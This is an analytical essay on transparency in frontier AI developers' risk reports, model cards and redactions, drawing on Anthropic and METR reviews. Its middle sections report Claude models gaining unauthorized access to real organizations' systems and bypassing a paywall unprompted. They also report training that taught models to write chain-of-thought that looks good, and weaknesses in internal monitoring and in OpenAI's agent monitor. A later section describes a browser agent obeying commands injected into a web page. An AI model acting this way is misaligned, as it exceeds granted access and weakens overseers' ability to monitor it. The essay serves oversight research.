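The best protection against a biased test is for somebody else to rerun it, which requires knowing how the developer ran it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often this information is public. They gathered 101,955 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests) from leaderboards, testing software and contributions by 30 organizations. Combining results for the same model, benchmark and measure of success left 50,461 combinations.

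Reuel and colleagues checked each result for a few basic fields, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one field was missing in 96.5% of cases, and the temperature was missing in 93.9%. For tests of agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent, but none of these results included either.

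The study compared developers with outsiders on 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both had reported on. On average, the developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and the outsiders 16.6%. The comparison is useful because it holds the model and the test constant, but 180 pairs is a small part of the collection, and the outsiders' rate was also low. A field may also be missing because the software that gathered the results failed to pick it up from a long document. The study therefore supports the narrow claim that, on the same tests, developers' published scores came with even less of the necessary detail than other people's.

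The study also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of models and benchmarks, so almost no score has a second one to compare it with. That party was often an outside tester rather than the developer. Reporting by the developer alone was most common for tests of agents, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. However, these are mostly public benchmarks, and the collection may omit companies' private tests, such as those of weapons knowledge.

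Reuel and colleagues compared scores that different organizations had reported on the same measure, and found gaps above their 5% limit in 94 of 181 groups. The rate was far lower, 7.2%, among all pairs with more than one reporting party, so the frequency depends heavily on what is counted. The limit is also not adjusted for sample size. Some gaps may be due to the kind of chance variation calculated above, but nobody can tell which ones without the missing settings.

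Outsiders would be unable to repeat some tests even if developers documented them perfectly. Simula found that some of Anthropic's headline results depended on in-house testing frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that the company does not offer to the public, and that this was common across the industry.

### Eleven months without filters

Better documentation of tests would also not have helped in the clearest known case of a developer being honestly unaware of a problem, which appears in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers, automatic filters meant to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's account of the report, until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

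About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic reports that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. It adds that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

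The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the recording of anything the filters would have caught, so reviewers received no alerts, just as if there had been no misuse.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors were supposed to try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger.

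This is reasonable evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to mark. Second, red-teaming would have given a malicious contractor the best cover, and Anthropic itself names a red-teaming role as the likely way in. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 marked, and five of those 378 were real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time.

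Anthropic also corrected an earlier rating. In its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, it had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it changed the February rating to low. This correction was separate from the better-known increase in its misalignment rating, which led Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

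Nothing in the published account suggests that the February report was written with knowledge of the gap. If it was not, its rating was a sincere opinion, and a reader with all the drafts and notes would have found nothing to object to. Anthropic is also the source of this account, but a company that had knowingly hidden the gap in February would have had little reason to reveal it in August and lower its own ratings.

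The same report describes other mistakes that Anthropic was slow to notice. Developers often look for misbehavior in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards the model based on this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it less useful as a warning. Passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the report show that training had accidentally done this in a small share of episodes for several models, from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic admits that it had believed it had removed almost all sources of this error, then found more. It had also set up filters meant to keep certain harmful transcripts out of the training data wrongly for several generations of models without noticing.

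### How far incentives keep companies honest

Many people would reply that companies have good reasons to tell the truth. Customers and governments will stop trusting a developer they catch lying. Its staff know a great deal and can object, resign or talk to reporters. In California, false statements about catastrophic risk can also bring a fine. The documents seem to support this view, since a company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to publish the failures described above.

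Some demanding readers have come round to this view, at least in part. Mowshowitz was skeptical of risk reports at first but now says he was wrong. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His good opinion assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* strongly criticizes the company's processes, but thanks it for reporting the problem openly enough for others to examine. Claude's review also suggests that there was argument inside the company. It says the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides.

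These pressures probably work well against outright lies, which leave evidence and can ruin a reputation. They are weaker against bias, because no single choice of test, setting or adjective looks like an offense, and the people making the choices may sincerely think them justified. They do very little against honest ignorance. Employees could not have warned the public about the problem with the contractor platforms if none of them had noticed it, and an outside reader of the company's arguments might not have found it either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. A review of that kind can test the reasoning but will not discover an incident that the company has missed.

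Fear of liability may even discourage a company from searching its old transcripts, since it can't be made to disclose anything embarrassing that it never finds. A competitor's disclosure can prompt a company to search. When OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, Anthropic responded by reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reports three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic might have found these cases eventually without OpenAI's disclosure.

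Anthropic says it disclosed the contractor failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Readers cannot tell from this silence whether the rivals checked and found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or did not check.

Anthropic closed the contractor gap in April and disclosed it in August. It had good reason to wait until the gap was closed, since announcing an open hole in a weapons filter would invite people to use it. As a result, a risk report will mostly cover failures the company has already found and fixed. A reader in February could not have learned about the gap from any document, even a candid one. Some failures stay out of public view even later, such as an incident that Anthropic redacted in full from the August report.

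Outsiders who want to know what else is missing usually have to ask the company. In a follow-up letter about the three cybersecurity cases, the Office of Rep. Casar asked what the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's review had covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Only Anthropic has the records needed to answer. Regarding the contractor platforms, it has already conceded that its discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

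## Redaction and omission

Anthropic could not have disclosed the contractor gap in February because it had not yet found it. In other cases, a company knows something and decides not to publish it. That can be the right decision, for example when a system card would otherwise include working instructions for a nerve agent. But an omission made for a good reason can look the same as one made to hide a problem, and readers have to judge which it is.

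### How companies withhold information

A redaction is the easiest form of withholding to deal with, because the company marks it. In early 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage, meaning actions the model might take on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), five passages are missing from the public version, and a footnote marks each gap and gives Anthropic's reason for the removal.

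Readers can't see where a report has left something out. For the same report, Anthropic ran an automated scan to estimate how far its training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which the report did not mention. Anthropic had people check that the unscanned tasks looked no more worrying than the others, so the failure probably mattered little. But the public knows about it only because METR included it in its review.

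Developers sometimes omit a whole document, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card. They can also disclose an omission only in part. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic calls the safety failures in its August 2026 risk report a "representative sample". Readers can tell that there were others, but not how many there were or how Anthropic chose the ones it described.

Abstraction means replacing a precise statement with a vaguer one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups cases of misbehavior into four categories without naming the organizations affected. In one category, Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Axios has reported a case that fits this description, in which Claude bypassed a paywall, without being asked to, to collect total vote counts for the state of Georgia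 during an internal statistics project. If this is one of the October cases, Anthropic described the model's behavior accurately but left out that the data came from an election.

Finally, a developer can publish a conclusion without publishing the evidence for it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos models, quotes the company's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, and it called this both its most direct evidence and the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly".

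Withheld evidence does not always show up as a redaction, so counting redactions can understate how much a developer has left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a separate, unpublished Anthropic document that included an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of research and the questions in a staff survey.

### When the reasons hold up

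Companies usually withhold information to prevent misuse, protect security, keep trade secrets, respect privacy or honor a partner's request for confidentiality. California's SB 53 recognizes some of these reasons. Each is valid in some cases, but companies can use any of them to withhold more than it justifies.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold methods but a much weaker reason to withhold results. A terrorist could use a procedure for growing a pathogen, but would learn very little from a model's score of 60% on a set of questions about pathogens, except perhaps that the model is worth trying. A company that withholds both should explain what harm publishing the score could do.

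Security concerns justify not disclosing a weakness until attackers can no longer use it. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. By August it could describe the episode without putting anyone at risk. Similarly, in October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, describing the system as it had existed on and before July 21. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, though METR had not verified this.

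Developers have a reason to keep the details of how they monitor their models private. Future models may learn from public text, so a detailed description of a monitor could reach the models it is meant to watch. This reason doesn't apply to a general statement of how well the monitor performs.

Trade secrets cause the most trouble because the facts that would help a rival are often the ones that bear on the risk. To judge whether a new model is much more capable than the last, an outsider would want to know how much more computing power went into it and what changed in its training. A competitor would want the same information. Almost everything inside a company has some commercial value, so a developer could cite trade secrets to redact nearly any passage. AI developers can also argue, as most industries cannot, that publishing their techniques would speed up their rivals and make the whole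 field more dangerous. This argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would have kept the techniques secret anyway.

Privacy usually justifies removing a name and not much else. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a remark by a researcher METR interviewed at Anthropic in 2026, who said some experiments used to go untried because each could take a day or more to set up. The remark is just as informative without the researcher's name. In a small team, a detailed story may identify the person anyway, so the company may have to remove more.

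Anthropic said it left out the organizations' names on October 9 to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because the organizations had asked not to be named. The first reason should no longer apply once the organizations fix the weaknesses. The second deserves some weight, but an organization may ask only because it is embarrassed, and a developer that promises confidentiality to all its partners will always have a reason to withhold information. Anthropic did brief the White House and notify each government agency involved, so the people best placed to act had more information than the public.

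A sound reason for redaction must still outweigh the public's interest in knowing. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) argued that publishing the removed text would have drawbacks without a "commensurate public benefit". It also let METR and its own technical employees read that text. This offers some protection against a false excuse, since any of those employees could have recognized one.

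### What readers can infer from silence

A well-known argument in economics, of which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, holds that customers can infer what a company chooses not to disclose. Suppose that five companies have models whose safety ranges from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that each can prove its score at no cost. If all five stay silent, customers will assume that each has the average score of 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 are better off publishing, so they do. Customers then assume that a silent company has a 2, the average of the remaining scores, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the company with a 2 also publishes. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and customers can work out its score.

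A redaction does not always mean that a company is hiding bad results. Readers could assume that it did, and companies would disclose without being required to, only if companies could prove what they publish, publishing did them no harm, and customers knew that a company had a score and noticed its absence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) shows that the assumption also fails if silence might have an innocent explanation. In the paper's model, investors cannot tell whether a manager is hiding information or has none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. A company that has a legitimate reason to withhold information can hide bad news in the same way.

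A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is bad. Assume that the company withholds every bad finding, and that it withholds a good finding with probability *q* because of trade secrets or some other legitimate reason. Then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{withheld}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 findings are bad, so *p* is 0.2, and the company withholds all 200. If it also withholds half of the 800 good findings, so *q* is 0.5, a third of the 600 withheld findings are bad.

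| Probability that the company withholds a good finding (*q*) | Chance that a withheld finding is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 20% |

The first row is the case Grossman and Milgrom described. In the last row the company withholds everything, so readers learn nothing from its silence and stay at the 20% they started from. A company with bad news therefore benefits if readers accept broad grounds for secrecy, even if most companies that use those grounds are honest. Narrow grounds lower *q* and make each remaining redaction more suspicious.

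Anthropic has published many of its own failures, so the assumption that a company withholds every bad finding is too harsh in its case. If a company withholds bad findings with probability *r*, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{withheld}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,q}$$

When *r* equals *q*, a redaction is no evidence of whether the withheld finding was good or bad. If a company withheld a quarter of its bad findings and half of its good ones, perhaps because it guards technical successes more closely than mistakes, the chance that a withheld finding was bad would be only about 11%. A redaction would then be mildly reassuring. Readers seldom know either number, so sensible people can disagree about what the same redaction implies.

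When an omission is unmarked, readers also don't know whether there was a finding to withhold. Suppose a company tests half of its 1,000 models for a fault, 20% of the models in each half have it, and the company publishes only the good results. Readers will see no result for 600 models, because the company never tested 500 and found the fault in another 100. The untested models include 100 more with the fault, so a third of the 600 are faulty, but the company knows about only half of those. Someone who treats silence about a model as proof of a cover-up will be wrong most of the time, even though there is good reason to worry about the model.

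An outside reviewer who reads the full text can help readers judge whether a withheld finding is bad. Suppose that, among the 600 withheld findings, a reviewer would call the redaction harmless for 90% of the 400 good ones and 20% of the 200 bad ones. The reviewer would then endorse 360 redactions of good findings and 40 of bad ones, so the chance that an endorsed redaction hides a bad finding would be 10%, down from 33% without the review. These figures are invented, but METR has reviewed Anthropic's unpublished material several times since 2025, and its reviews give some idea of what a company actually withholds.

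### METR's first two reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) concerns Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, whether it accepted the stated reasons for them, whether they struck a reasonable balance, and whether any were material to its disagreements with the report.

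METR found the redactions relatively small and justified on balance. They covered details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of internal research. METR agreed that these details were either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and thought that publishing them would do little for transparency or safety, or even do harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. Without that confirmation, an outsider could not rule out further cuts elsewhere in the text.

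The review led to one useful change. Some of the missing material explained why Anthropic did not think Opus 4 was dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR needed this material to agree with the report's conclusions and recommended that Anthropic summarize it. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, along with an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The report still did not include the estimate itself.

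METR had also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind METR's assessment. It published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. METR had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before it was published.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. The report had five redacted passages. Anthropic said it redacted four to protect intellectual property and the fifth to protect public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added operational security as a reason for the fifth. It judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's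 understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

The unmarked omissions were more interesting. METR had sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's views. In one, Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, which led METR to withdraw an objection. In another, Anthropic said privately that its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had some methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. That made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to suspect errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

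METR's favorable verdict covers only the five marked passages, which hardly mattered. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published each of the private answers, some of which were important.

### The incident missing from the August report

Anthropic removed an entire incident from its August 2026 risk report. The public knows the incident was important because of a review by Mythos 5, the Claude model that Anthropic had asked to compare the draft with its internal records and to assess, among other things, whether the company had redacted too much. According to The Next Web, the model judged the incident to be among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. It wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that the company could have published an abstract version.

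The model declared its conflict of interest, which goes beyond ordinary loyalty. Anthropic trained the model, chose its question and decided which records it could search. The report was also about whether models like this one can be trusted, so relying on the model's review means assuming part of the answer. The model may not have known everything that weighed against publication, such as a promise to another organization or an investigation in progress. Its claim that the incident was important is therefore more persuasive than its claim that Anthropic could safely have described it.

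Anthropic could still have given an abstract account of what kind of thing the model did, how serious it was, whether the company's own monitoring caught it and whether it had happened more than once. In October it published a roughly similar post about Claude's actions on real websites, without naming the organizations. Some incidents may be so unusual that even an outline would reveal the secret, but the company could at least say that this was why it gave no outline.

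Anthropic accepted the model's three criticisms as fair. It said that the first two, about an overly reassuring section and the repeated failure of a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, would have been worth addressing in more detail. It did not say this about the third, which concerned the redacted incident. Mowshowitz said he was a bit worried that the redaction might hide something worse, and he connected the missing incident with the section in which Anthropic evaluates its internal monitoring.

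Two months later METR published its review of the report's chapter on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The redacted incident may or may not be among them. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

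In March, METR had judged that the redacted passages made little difference. By October, it judged that someone who read only the public version would think Anthropic monitored its models better than it did. METR's review contained no redactions, although Anthropic had the right to make them and even to veto publication. METR could tell readers that the hidden examples made the monitoring look worse, but readers couldn't judge how much worse without seeing them.

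The reviews show that the information Anthropic left unpublished included some that reassured METR, such as the explanation for the refusals, and some that worried it, such as the examples about monitoring. In the formula, *q* and *r* are therefore both above zero, but their values can't be estimated from a handful of cases, all from one company and one reviewer.

### The November assessment

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March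 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that its evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Readers could therefore check only part of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

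METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table is a good example of how to redact because it shows readers what type of evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, and it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

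METR was able to publish valuable evidence, including scores for models that Anthropic had never released. The scores were on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models undercut the argument that the Mythos models were a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed, which someone could make from the public models alone. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's main analysis estimated that the scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, although other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

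The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a more serious loss. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them, because Anthropic redacted the account of the search. Mowshowitz suspects that METR published only the arguments it was allowed to make, and that the full case for acceleration is stronger. He may be right, but METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might therefore have produced more disagreement instead of settling the question.

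Between October 2025 and November 2026, the redactions grew from relatively small cuts to most of the key evidence. This does not by itself show that Anthropic became more secretive, because METR was also seeing far more. The amount redacted is a poor measure of openness, since a developer that shows an outsider nothing has nothing to redact from the outsider's report. The subject had also changed. Secrets about training were incidental to the question of sabotage in 2025, but in 2026 METR was asking how fast Anthropic could improve its models, and the best evidence about that is the information a rival would want.

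The reviewer has incentives too. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR still disclosed that, partway through the process, Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Without METR's disclosure, readers would have had no reason to suspect that anyone had planned the check.

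Anthropic's reason for the redactions is strong for techniques but weak when only a number is withheld. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning threshold if automation causes it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

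The public sentence was thus less precise and more confident than the private one. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Publishing "roughly two" would have alerted the public that Anthropic might already have reached that threshold, without showing rivals how to speed up their research.

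## How documents differ between developers

Developers' documents are hard to compare, which makes it difficult to use one company's document to see what is missing from another's. Developers use different headings and publish at different times. They also define danger differently, so they can give opposite ratings to models that behave alike.

### Headings, subjects and coverage

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about using a model appeared under 97 of them, and even license terms under eight. A person can usually tell that two headings mean the same thing, but a program collecting facts from hundreds of cards will miss some of those facts.

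For each leading developer, the table shows what Mamirov and colleagues found most prominent in its document and the severe risks that METR listed in December 2025 from the developer's safety framework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The review did not include DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. According to Stelling and colleagues, DeepSeek has neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

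| Developer | Document (2025) | Prominent subjects | Risks in the safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agents, alignment, the model's inner workings, model welfare | CBRN, cyber operations, autonomous AI research |
| OpenAI | System card, GPT-5 | Outside red-teaming, biology, cybersecurity, deception | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
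| Google | Model card, Gemini 3 Pro | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Meta | Model cards, Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, safeguards, fine-tuning | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological |
| xAI | Model card, Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks | Malicious use (including CBRN and cyber), loss of control |
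| DeepSeek | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | No published framework |

Anthropic, OpenAI and others have since released newer models with their own cards, but the table still shows why the same missing test can mean different things in two companies' documents. Meta's framework did not cover AI systems that speed up AI research, so a Meta card without a test for that ability would have been consistent with the company's policy. The same omission from an OpenAI card would have raised questions, because OpenAI's framework did cover that ability.

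Cards also differ in how much they depend on other documents. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model showed no new worrying properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". This avoids repetition, but part of the evidence for the Opus 5 card's conclusion is in another card. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic raised its risk estimate from very low to low, but the older rating remains in the Opus 5 card's summary.

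OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra and a shorter document, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The overview mostly compares the model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes Astra as safer in higher-risk situations. A customer choosing between OpenAI and Google learns little from this comparison, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still be less safe than a competitor's.

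The biggest gap in coverage is for models that only a company's staff can use. Delaney points out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. A model card published on release day therefore describes the risks of that period only after it has ended. Anthropic and OpenAI cover internal use in different documents, so an outsider has to know where to look before comparing them. Delaney proposes a single standard for reporting on internal use under the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

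### Where each company draws the line

Companies that name the same risk may measure it differently. METR collected their definitions in the December 2025 edition of its comparison of twelve frameworks. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High level applied to a model that gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. Meta considered how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario.

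The choice of baseline becomes more important as more companies build capable models. Suppose five companies release models that are equally able to help a novice make a known weapon. By OpenAI's definition all five are High, because none of that help existed in 2021. Under Meta's wording, the fifth company could argue that its model enables nothing unique, since four others already offer the same help. OpenAI's approach is better for judging what the whole industry has added, though Meta's is more useful for judging what one more model adds. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, as Meta's wording allows, could all weaken their standards together.

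Developers can use the same word for different levels of risk. If a model made it much easier for someone with little skill to produce and deliver a known biological weapon, Microsoft's framework would rate it Critical, while OpenAI's would rate it High unless it had further abilities. A reader who compared the two ratings would wrongly conclude that Microsoft had the more dangerous model.

Of the twelve frameworks in the December edition of METR's comparison, nine had conditions for halting deployment, one more than in March, and eight had conditions for halting development. Eleven covered the protection of model weights, and all twelve included safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability.

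These figures count policies that include an element, however weakly the company commits to it. For example, METR counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but xAI described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially despite their common elements.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025, some developers released major models before publishing the usual documents, or without publishing them at all. British lawmakers complained about Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4. Meta did publish model cards for it. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card. Stelling and colleagues report that the model exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and that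 the final version left those thresholds out.

Several of these companies have since been more punctual. By November 2025 xAI had published a model card for Grok 4.1, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI published the Astra card, it launched the model only to customers in a program called Daybreak, with broader availability to follow, so most users could read the card before they could use the model. Mowshowitz's review shows that Anthropic had published its card for Fable 5.2 within two days of the launch.

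A card published promptly may still be incomplete. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training the model. It also explained how one of them related to the training and to the break-in at Hugging Face, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone who relied on the first version would have missed these warnings. Readers are still better off when a company publishes a card promptly and corrects it openly than when it publishes a complete card after millions of people have started using the model.

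### Why an absence is ambiguous

A missing result is harder to interpret than a missing document. If a model card reports no test of whether the model can manipulate people, the developer may not have run one, may have run one and not published the result, or may have reported it elsewhere.

Companies seldom say whether they considered the risks they leave out. Cohere's framework is an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote Cohere's explanation that it left out radiological and nuclear risks and AI systems that replicate themselves because research on whether such dangers will arise is immature and often lacks a clear theory of how they would cause harm. Readers may find this unconvincing, but they at least know that Cohere considered these risks and decided not to include them.

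For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents, covering 45 items for each. They used three labels where they had nothing to report. "None found" meant that they found no public information, "None" that they confirmed the thing did not exist, and "Not applicable" that the item was irrelevant to that agent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% had responded in any form by publication, and only four provided substantive comments, so many of the "None found" entries remained ambiguous.

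The gaps in disclosure were concentrated in the safety items. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%). The second count is not entirely settled, since the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* puts it at 198.

The university also reports that 13 of the agents operated at "frontier levels" of autonomy, and that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. The other nine may still have been tested. Most agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may have its own system card, and Staufer and colleagues deliberately counted only information about the agent. But a model's card can't cover everything that a different company later builds around the model. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in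 agent, carried out tasks without stopping for the user's approval. In 2025 security researchers found that it could follow commands in the text of a malicious web page. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, although Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks.

Reuel and colleagues treat each empty field in their collection of test results as a claim the developer has not made, rather than as an error. This is fair to a company that had no reason to run a test, and it stops readers from assuming a good result. A checklist in their paper also covers whether a report fills in every field or explains why it doesn't, and even a brief explanation would resolve most of the ambiguity.

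### Three model reports and the STREAM standard

Even when developers report the same kind of test, they may leave out different details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover matters such as the number of questions, how the testers graded answers, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, and how human experts performed.

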